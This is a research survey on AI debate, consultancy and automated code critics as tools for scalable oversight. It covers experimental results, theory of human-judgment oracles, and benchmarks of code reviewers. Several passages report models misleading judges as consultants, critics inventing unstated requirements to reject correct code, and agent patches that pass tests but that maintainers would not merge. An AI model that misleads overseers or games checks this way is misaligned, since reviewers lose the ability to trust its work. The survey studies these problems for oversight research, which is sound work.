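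On the programming problems, debate scored 14.0 points higher than consultancy in macro-F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) with Qwen3.5-122B arguing and Qwen3.5-35B judging. On the puzzles, it scored 14.0 points higher with two Gemini models and 15.7 higher with two Claude Opus models. There was no reliable difference in the other two pairings, both on programming, where debate scored 1.4 points higher with OpenAI's gpt-oss models and 0.2 lower with a smaller Qwen pair. The experiment could have missed gains of up to about three to five points in these two pairings.

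A later post on the same project, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added three pairings on mathematics. The table shows the judges' macro-F1 according to what they saw.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | Solution and proposer's defense (consultancy) | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
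| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Math, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Math, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Math, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

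Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy. But in one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge scored 74.6 with debate and 75.0 with only the solution (first column). The proposer's defense in consultancy had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back up. In the first three rows, debate also beat the solution alone by at least 15 points, so those gains don't depend on consultancy being a weak baseline.

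Most of the improvement came from rejecting more bad solutions. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, mistaken approvals fell from 16.0 percent of all verdicts under consultancy to 8.7 percent under debate, while mistaken rejections hardly changed.

However, the size of the gain depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and work through an example itself. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the larger Qwen judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate. This cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse.

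A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favor debate and that the format was really a grader with some extra scaffolding. Elasky and colleagues answered the first point by reporting plain accuracy, which also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points, in the three pairings from the original paper whose macro-F1 had improved. They conceded most of the second, since their critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. The results support getting an independent check, but they provide little evidence about whether making two models argue against each other brings out the truth.

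### What separates the pairings that gained

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that for debate to help, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims itself rather than merely repeat them.

In all five original pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but two of the pairings still failed, so this advantage isn't enough on its own. In those two, the critic checked solutions about as well as the judge did. It was slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing and 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing.

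One programming problem shows both parts of the condition. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is five. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than the number of nodes, so it would accept three nodes with a total of three, which no tree can satisfy. The judge, seeing only the solution, worked through the sample inputs and approved it. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge rederived it, made up its own three-node test and rejected the program.

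The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic had found that the program printed 4 when the input was zero, but the correct output was 1. The judge replied with a table in which it claimed that the program treated zero as a special case. The program had no such special case, but the judge approved it with 99 percent confidence.

These examples fit a wider pattern. In the three pairings that gained, judges checked for themselves in at least 88 percent of their correct verdicts in full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31 percent of its correct debate verdicts. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67 and 53 percent. Another model, Claude Opus, classified the transcripts, and no person has checked its work, so the large contrasts are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

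Five pairings are too few to establish the condition. Both parts of it failed in the same two pairings, so the results don't show whether a good critic would help a careless judge or a mediocre critic would help a careful one. The debater and judge also always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. The researchers present the condition as a hypothesis and recommend measuring the critic and judge on a small labeled sample before relying on debate for a new kind of task.

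### Why rebuttals added nothing

Removing the speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference. In the three original pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases.

The likely reason is that a good opening contains something the judge can test, such as a failing input or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. Testing it gives the judge the answer, and further argument doesn't sway judges who won't test it. The prime-counting game needs its later rounds to narrow the dispute, but a programming error that shows up on a three-node tree is small enough to check from the start.

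Rebuttals can also fail because debaters ignore each other's points. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

This result applies to judging finished answers. Rebuttals could still help in training, where debaters might learn to argue better because they expect a reply. Kenton and others have since studied debate as a training method.

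### Is a better critic just better informed?

The critic and the judge start with the same problem and solution, but the critic has analyzed them before it speaks. If it has discovered that the program accepts an impossible tree, it knows a fact about this case that the judge doesn't. On that reading, the critic's advantage is model-held context after all, even though the judge could have worked out the same fact. Christiano's informed-oversight problem also covers this case.

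Some of the data fit this reading well. In the three original pairings that gained, judges who saw the critic's opening scored within three points of the critic, as though they had mainly received its findings. When Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the critic, replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge on the same transcripts, the critic's opening still raised the judge's macro-F1 by 4.6 points over seeing the solution alone, or 5.7 with the simpler prompt. The judge and critic were now the same model, with no difference in skill, so the remaining benefit probably came from the extra work the critic had done.

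The larger effect of that replacement supports the opposite conclusion. The stronger judge scored 80.5 in consultancy, compared with 69.2 for the weaker one, while the debate score stayed at about 83. Debate's advantage therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A more capable judge can find the programming error without being told, but even a very skilled judge couldn't deduce what happens on an unseen page of a story. This suggests that a more skilled judge could work out most of what the critic supplied.

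Information alone also wasn't always enough. The gpt-oss judge had been told exactly which input to try, and Kenton and colleagues' logic judges had often been told where the flaw was. Software can confirm that a quotation from a hidden story is real, but checking a claimed programming error requires working through the program, and these judges couldn't run it. A maintainer who can run the program on the failing input needs much less skill to use the same criticism.

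Elasky and colleagues doubt that even the successful judges did much independent checking. They measured the judge's recall, the share of a class of solutions that it labels correctly. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, and they suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same judge nearly always verified before reaching a correct verdict. The critic probably makes its mistakes on problems that are also harder for the judge, so the drop exaggerates the judge's dependence. But a judge can trace a program line by line and still rely on the critic to decide where to look.

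### When the shared material is incomplete

Before settling on these programming problems, the researchers tried BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 Python tasks. With debate, judges approved 90 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to faults in the tasks, and their automated review found at least one problem in 57 percent of them.

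In one task, the program had to produce a series covering a range of dates, and the description said to count both the start and end dates. January 1 to January 10 should therefore have given ten days, but the hidden test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed, all reasonably, and the test marked them all wrong. They had the same material and enough skill to understand it, but the requirement that decided the grade was in a test file none of them had seen.

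## Can debate use knowledge that only the reviewer has?

In the date-counting task, neither the debaters nor the judge had seen the test file that required nine days instead of ten. Suppose only the judge had read it. Both debaters would still argue from the written description, while the judge would know the fact that decided the case. The maintainer who remembers the rounding rule is in the same position as this judge.

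Most of the relevant work is theoretical and relies on the strong assumption that the debaters can already tell what the judge would say.

### The human-judgment oracle

In computer science, an oracle is a system that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses one to represent human judgment. Anyone in the debate can ask this *human-judgment oracle* a yes-or-no question, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, and get the human's answer.

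A black box is a reasonable model of a person's judgment because nobody can write out the rules that person follows. However, some of the best-known theorems about checking the work of a single powerful machine are false when the work depends on a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by making two machines compete.

A real person answers the judge's questions to the oracle, but when a debater consults it, the model predicts what a person would say, using its original training data and what it has learned from earlier debates. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so a debate can rely on thousands of predicted judgments and very few real ones. After training, no person takes part, and the system accepts the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

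In the original theory, the debaters had unlimited computing power. In *doubly-efficient debate*, an honest debater beats a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power while doing only slightly more work than solving the problem would take. In the simplest version, a proposer writes out every step of its reasoning, a critic points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the reasoning has *T* steps, the honest debaters' work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgments stays constant.

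People don't always agree, so in another version the proposer predicts a probability. In one example, the proposer is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

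The published protocol requires very accurate predictions. The required accuracy depends on a number *K*, which limits how much small changes in people's answers can alter the final result. Even when *K* is 1, the proposer loses if its prediction is off by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Measuring the share that precisely would take tens of millions of ratings of a single step. That number is constant in the theorem's sense, because it doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning, and a tighter proof might reduce it. But the debaters would still have to know their reviewers extremely well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

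### Counting judgments and counting bits

Two papers from 2026 ask how little a judge can get away with checking, but they measure different things.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) counts questions to the human-judgment oracle. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on how the claim was put together, and the proposer then splits that one. After *d* rounds, a person judges a single small claim.

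The critic doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and the proposer says that two thirds do. If the claim is actually false, the proposer must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it listed as supportive. A critic who picks one of the papers listed as supportive at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one. If the proposer instead says that 50 of 99 papers are supportive, a single false report could change the result, so the critic can object that the argument is too fragile, and the proposer loses.

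Li and colleagues call the measure of fragility ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. Each run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, so with two rounds of splitting and ρ = 4, the chance is at least one in 16. Catching it reliably takes a number of runs roughly proportional to ρ^*d*, each ending in one human judgment. Li and colleagues also prove that a critic and judge working together can't do this with substantially fewer questions to the human, as long as human judgment remains a black box.

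*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the bits the judge has to read from the problem and the debate transcript. The paper calls the smallest sufficient number the *debate query complexity*. If a circuit of *s* simple gates can compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which come to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates.

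Reading a bit takes far less effort than deciding whether a paper is sound, so the 23 bits can't be counted as 23 human judgments. The bit-counting result also doesn't involve a human oracle. The debaters and the judge all know from the start which function defines the correct answer, so the judge has no private knowledge for the debate to use.

### The payments patch as a debate

Suppose a proposer defends the patch that adds up the payment fees and rounds only once. It offers three sub-claims, all of which must be true for the patch to be acceptable:

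1. The new function is faster.
2. The existing tests pass.
3. Nobody outside the project needs each fee rounded separately.

The debaters can settle the first claim by timing the code and the second by running the tests. The third is false, but only the maintainer can settle it.

A critic with a perfect oracle would predict that the maintainer would deny the third sub-claim, so it would contest that sub-claim. The maintainer would then explain about the partner's books and reject the patch. But a real critic has only the code, the tests and the documents, none of which mention the partner, so its best guess may be that the third sub-claim is true. An honest critic would then have no objection, and the patch would be accepted without anyone asking the maintainer about rounding.

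Picking a sub-claim at random, as Li and colleagues suggest, solves part of this problem. The critic would pick the third sub-claim one time in three without knowing it was false, and would have a 96 percent chance of picking it at least once in eight runs. The question could also remind the maintainer of a rule they hadn't thought to mention. But asking about all three sub-claims would be simpler. If there were 300 and all had to be true, each run would have a one in 300 chance of picking the false one, so random picking would save no work compared with asking about every one.

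This only works if someone writes down the third sub-claim. A proposer with no information about the partner might support the patch with only two sub-claims, that it is faster and that it passes the tests. Li and colleagues exclude incomplete lists like this one by requiring that correct answers to the sub-claims always lead to the correct answer overall, and they assume that a person can easily verify that a list meets this requirement. But the maintainer would notice that this list omits rounding only if they remembered the rule without a reminder.

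Random picking doesn't help an honest proposer either. Li and colleagues' guarantee that honesty wins holds only if the proposer can work out the right answer to every sub-claim, consulting the oracle where necessary. Here the proposer doesn't know whether the patch is acceptable, so it can't tell which side to defend.

### Learning from the reviewer's verdicts

A proposer that loses because of the rounding rule could learn from the loss. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters knew the judge. In their model, the debaters start with a set of judges they might be facing. They see only the verdicts, not the correct answers, and each verdict rules out the judges who would have decided differently.

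Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases debaters who compete can't learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This may be because a debater trying to win has little incentive to make the arguments that would reveal most about the judge.

Wrong verdicts can also cause many more mistakes during learning. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each example, its error rate can fall to about the rate of wrong labels. In debate, some problems take only *d* mistakes to learn from a reliable judge, but *k* wrong verdicts on them force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. These are constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often real debaters would face this problem.

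The rounding rule could cause trouble in both ways. The set of possible judges has to include one who cares about separate rounding, but debaters may never think of such a judge if no document suggests one. And if a maintainer forgets the rule on a busy day and approves the patch, the debaters learn from that wrong verdict that rounding once is fine.

### Are people the final authority on values?

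Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who study how to combine human and AI raters, argue that oversight will always need people where values are concerned. Something is a human value only if humans hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI's action, even under the best conditions for judging it, the action by definition isn't in line with human values. On this view, people are the source of information about human values, even if they struggle to state those values or work out what follows from them, especially in a hurry.

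A commenter objected that people's answers change with the situation and the framing of the question. People sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection, and might prefer to let a nonhuman process decide. Giving them more time to think may not solve this, because some people regard snap judgments as an important part of being human. The commenter also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would say about its plans and use the prediction as feedback, so the committee wouldn't need to meet if the prediction was accurate.

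The predicted committee does the same job as the debaters' oracle. Bridgers and colleagues reply that people would still have to check whether the predictions were right, and keep checking, since values change and a model might behave differently once it is in use. They accept that people could be less involved if the predictions proved accurate.

Their reply seems even stronger for tacit context. A model could understand human psychology very well and still not know that this maintainer once spent a week on a partner's books. Greater skill might lead it to suspect that somebody depends on the rounding, but it would still have to ask to be sure.

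However, the argument from definition doesn't extend to the rounding rule. The maintainer has authority over what they want, but they can be wrong about how the partner's software works, since the partner may have changed it recently. A debater could show that the maintainer was wrong about the rule by producing the partner's new specification, but no specification could show how much risk the maintainer should accept for a faster function.

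### Judges whose beliefs the debaters can't see

The closest experiments use judges who already have an opinion that the debaters don't know about. In one of these, Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but consultancy didn't. The debate result comes from 92 people and the consultancy result from 80, out of 507 participants across five experiments.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. They then answered a more specific question on the same topic, read a debate about it and answered again. The table shows the results for the 92 people in the debate group, split by whether their general belief was correct.

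| General belief at the start | People | Right before debate | Right after debate | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |

Both groups improved, although neither improvement is statistically reliable on its own. In debate, only four of the 38 people who first answered the specific question correctly changed to the wrong answer, compared with 18 of 41 in consultancy. The average confidence of people in the consultancy group rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, even though they were slightly less accurate.

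In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a subject on which people have stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued with access to reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in 448 consultancies.

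Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The abstract reports a 15.2 percent improvement for people with mainstream beliefs, but that figure is the gap between their final accuracy and that of similar people in consultancy, whose accuracy had fallen.

Again, judges who started with the right answer were less likely to abandon it in a debate than in a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6 percent of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept it only 49.3 percent of the time. A maintainer who clearly remembers the partner's complaints might be harder to persuade than someone with an opinion about masks, but neither study tested that kind of knowledge.

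The results for model judges were mixed. Carro and colleagues instructed the judges to hold a correct or mistaken general belief. Debate reinforced whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given, raising its accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with the correct belief and lowering it from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with the mistaken one. With a mistaken belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if they heard good reasons, so some of these differences may reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

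Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss the debates, which is relevant when only one person on a team knows the rule. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who had been given the correct belief abandoned the right answer 16.5 percent of the time, while minority judges with the mistaken belief adopted it only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, these figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, so discussion favored the right answer.

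### Why a belief is only a partial substitute for context

In both studies, the debaters could know the right answer without help from the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 had probably learned about supersonic airliners in training, and Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o sources on COVID-19. The judge's hidden belief mainly affected how hard the judge would be to persuade. A debater facing the maintainer, by contrast, lacks a fact it needs to find the right answer.

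This may be why telling the debaters about the judge made so little difference. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges personas that included views on vaccines and masks. The judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 percent when they didn't. Telling a debater about the rounding rule should matter much more, because the rule determines whether the patch is acceptable.

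About half of the judges' general beliefs in Carro and colleagues' study were also false by design, so a successful debate often had to change the judge's mind. When the judge has correct context, a successful debate should help the judge apply it, even if both debaters disagree with it. The 47 people with a correct general belief were closest to this situation, and they improved from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Debate might have helped them use what they knew, but the improvement could also be chance, and a debater probably knew the same fact and stated it for them.

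### Hiding the story from the debaters

A more direct test would reverse the hidden-story experiments by letting the judge read the story and showing the debaters only the question and the two answers. Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier debate research describes experiments that hid a text from the judge, but none that hid one from the debaters.

A judge who has the whole story would probably gain nothing from debaters who haven't read it. Khan and colleagues' model judge rarely went wrong when it had the full text. The debaters could argue only about which answer sounded more plausible, and the test's wrong answers were chosen to sound plausible, so being assigned the correct side would give a debater little advantage. In the earlier experiments, adding arguments to quotations lowered accuracy even though the debaters had read the story, so a small loss seems more likely than a gain.

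The outcome is harder to predict for a judge who read the story a month ago, whose situation is closer to the maintainer's. Debaters might work out what would settle the question without knowing the answer. In the Pashkov story, one debater could say that a man looking for scapegoats would plant evidence against them, and the judge might then remember the invoice in the stolen car. But a single model could also prompt the judge's memory without a debate, so the experiment would need to compare debate with a simple list of questions as well as with the judge's unaided memory.

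It would also need to let the judge reject both answers. In the date-counting task, a judge who had read the test file would have had to do this.

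## When does a critic find real faults, and when does it lack the reviewer's context?

A critic can list any faults it finds, whereas a debater has to defend one of two answers even when both are wrong. The reviewer checks the critic's list before reaching a verdict, which should help because checking a fault is usually easier than finding it. If a critic of the payments patch writes that two requests can overwrite each other's stored results and names the line, the maintainer can look there first.

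Missing context can make a critic overlook a real fault or object to something that is fine. A critic that never saw a failing refund test may not mention refunds, and one that doesn't know a project still supports an old version of Python may complain that the code is outdated. Poor skill can cause the same errors, so counting them doesn't show whether the critic lacked context or skill.

OpenAI weighs the two errors against each other in its own code reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They want each comment's benefit to exceed its costs, so they look for comments that maximize

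P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 60 percent chance of being right, saves two hours if it is, takes ten minutes to check, and wastes another half hour if it is wrong. Its expected value is 72 − 10 − 12 = 50 minutes. Pointing out a typo in a private notebook could have negative value even though the typo is real. The time saved and lost differs between projects, so a critic needs some of the reviewer's context even to decide what is worth mentioning.

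### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Each summary covered one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary placed a story about a king named Steve in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

People who saw a model's critiques of summaries found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. Some of the summaries contained a deliberate flaw meant to mislead, and people with critiques found that flaw 50 percent more often. People could read the texts themselves, so the critic mainly directed their attention to things they had overlooked. However, finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to better verdicts.

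Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could say what the flaw was. They trained the same model on both tasks, so any difference would come from how it used its knowledge. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but this ability showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to detect flaws. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express as critiques. In that case, the model holds context that the reviewer lacks, and it could warn that something was wrong without giving the reviewer anything specific to check.

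### Bugs that the rater planted

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. It introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors first added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT was trained to write the kind they rated highly.

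Planting the bugs made critiques easier to judge during training, because a person who planted a bug knows at least one thing the critique should mention. Otherwise, a person who can't tell whether code is faulty can't easily tell a correct critique from a persuasive one. When contractors rated critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less often and the resulting critics were worse.

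The rater therefore had information that the critic lacked, but it only saved the work of searching for the planted bug. A skilled critic could in principle find such a bug from the request and the code, though it couldn't learn the rounding rule from them.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors paid to review the same code. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in more than 80 percent of comparisons on planted bugs, and in 63 percent on errors ChatGPT made on its own. The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because some didn't know the software library or the bug was hard to find.

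The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques found more real bugs but contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff by generating 28 candidate critiques and selecting the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus favored longer critiques. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as the model alone and included fewer false ones. People often deleted suggested comments but less often added their own.

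### Letting the critic explore the project

CriticGPT received only one question and one answer, while a real patch belongs to a larger project. Most later automated reviewers received only the changed lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical use. Their newer reviewer can search all of the project's files and run the code.

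In one study, people graded comments from two versions of a GPT-5 reviewer on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The version that could read the repository and run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than the version that saw only the changed lines. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further. Reading the repository gives the critic existing context, while running the code can produce evidence that nobody had before. The comparison can't show how much each contributed, because the two were added together.

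Developers change their code in response to 52.7 percent of the critic's comments. The figure is 46 percent for changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent and 53 percent for changes written by people. These figures measure usefulness only roughly, since a developer can ignore a correct comment or accept a wrong one. Trębacz (2025) recalled in a talk that she rejected several comments on her own code, then found after an hour's work that they were right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also had trouble because they lacked context that the code's maintainers had, so even the measurements of the critic's accuracy are uncertain.

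A reviewer with access to the repository still lacks some context. Trębacz said that it doesn't have the developer's specific intentions, and often doesn't have the full environment in which the code runs, so it has to guess. Trębacz and colleagues report that many apparent issues are false alarms or come from misreading what the user intended. During training, they can give an automated checker extra information about the task so it doesn't have to work out the intention, but a reviewer in everyday use often has only an incomplete specification.

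People reviewing an agent's code have the opposite problem. Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners about this for *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*. Practitioners complained that the agent didn't explain why it had chosen a solution, what alternatives it had considered or what it had assumed. They also complained about code that didn't match their intentions, which was the second most frequent of 12 topics, after broken code.

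### When more context adds noise

If the missing information is in the repository, an obvious remedy is to retrieve relevant extracts and add them to the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with *AACR-Bench*, which contains 200 proposed changes from 50 projects in ten programming languages. Its 1,505 review comments combine faults raised in the original human reviews with others that models suggested, and at least two engineers checked each one. About half of the comments require only the changed lines as context, a third require the whole file, and 15 percent require information from elsewhere in the repository.

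The table shows recall (the share of listed faults that each model found), followed by precision (the share of its comments that matched a listed fault). Every model also received the title and description of the change.

| Model | Changed lines only | With three retrieved extracts | Agent free to explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% / 8.7% | 42.9% / 8.0% | 10.1% / 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1% / 7.0% | 47.2% / 6.7% | 3.0% / 9.9% |
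| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% / 5.6% | 36.4% / 5.1% | 4.8% / 11.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.6% / 11.3% | 27.0% / 11.0% | 4.7% / 11.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 27.4% / 9.4% | 24.3% / 10.2% | 4.4% / 15.3% |

Here a language model chose the extracts for their similarity to the changed code. The extracts made little difference, and precision fell slightly for four of the five models. An older method based on shared words also changed F1, which combines precision and recall, by less than one point for each model. The paper reports a much larger drop for Claude, but its breakdown by type of fault shows that the rows for this method have the wrong model names. Zhang and colleagues identify noise from retrieved code as an important source of mistaken comments.

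The agents explored the repository themselves and made far fewer comments. Claude's average fell from 1.7 comments per block of changed code to 0.09. Its precision rose sharply, but it missed most of the faults it had found without exploring. The other models lost a similar or larger share of their recall and gained much less precision. They may have been at a disadvantage because all the agents ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models.

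These results are consistent with OpenAI's, because its reviewer could look for what it needed, whereas the retrieval methods supplied three extracts whether or not they helped. For example, the code most similar to a fee calculation may be another fee calculation, when the problem is in a report that uses the result. OpenAI also chose lower recall in return for fewer false alarms.

The precision figures probably understate how often the models were right. A comment counts as correct only if it matches the list, and 1,027 of the 1,505 listed faults were each found by only one model, which suggests that many real faults are missing from the list. All five models had also helped write the list, which may have raised their recall. More importantly, the list has no category for faults that depend on information outside the repository, so it can't measure whether a critic would notice the rounding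 problem in the payments patch.

### Objections to correct code

More context can't prevent every false objection, since critics reject correct code even when they have the full requirement. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether it met the written requirement.

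When GPT-4o could answer only yes or no, it rejected 26.2 percent of the correct programs in one set of tasks and 35.9 percent in another. When it also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, it rejected 73.2 and 87.9 percent. The fuller instructions made it stricter with faulty programs too. In the second set, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. The change was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from rejecting 26.2 percent of the correct programs in the first set to rejecting 36.0 percent.

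These rates come from short exercises and mostly older models, so they may not apply to a current reviewer that can run code. The reasons for the rejections are more informative. In 48.2 percent of the 4,190 wrong rejections, the critic claimed a logic error that didn't exist. In 13.2 percent it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as the last item in a list, and in 11.7 percent it misread the requirement. Most of the errors were thus about material that the critic had in full. In another 14.1 percent, the critic relied on a requirement that nobody had set.

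Guessing at an unstated requirement isn't always a fault, however. A critic that guessed somebody relied on the old rounding would be right, even though it had no more evidence for that guess than for a requirement it made up.

Jin and Chen suggest making critics cite the exact requirement the code violates and give an input that shows the failure. This would remove many invented objections, but also rule out the correct objection about rounding, because no written requirement supports it. They also suggest separating possible risks from confirmed violations, which suits this case better. The critic could then ask whether anyone relies on the old rounding, without claiming that the patch is wrong.

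They also built a filter that runs both the original program and the critic's proposed fix. It overrules the rejection if the original passes the tests and the fix either fails them or passes and produces the same results as the original on additional inputs. On average, this reduced wrong rejections from 54.8 to 16.3 percent in the first set of tasks and from 69.0 to 28.9 percent in the second, though slightly more faulty programs were accepted in some settings. But the filter depends on the quality of its tests. If none of the payments tests used amounts where the two ways of rounding differ, it would overrule a correct objection to the patch.

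### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainer

The same limit applies when tests replace the reviewer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has compared automated tests with human judgments of whether a project could merge a change into its main code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not seen the tests, passed all of them in 38 percent of its attempts. METR then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge. The reviewers estimated that the four passing changes needed another 26 minutes of work on average. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch.

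In that study, METR's own reviewers made the judgments. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without being told who or what wrote each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems with automated tests. The maintainers would have refused about half of the changes that passed the tests.

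That estimate allows for disagreement among maintainers. METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent rate would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests.

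The agents were at a disadvantage because they got a single attempt, while a human contributor could usually revise a change after comments. But they also benefited, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on these old versions of the code. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better.

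OpenAI stopped using this set of problems in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reason as increasing contamination, meaning that test material has entered the models' training data. Contamination would tend to raise test scores, which is another reason not to treat a pass as proof of useful work.

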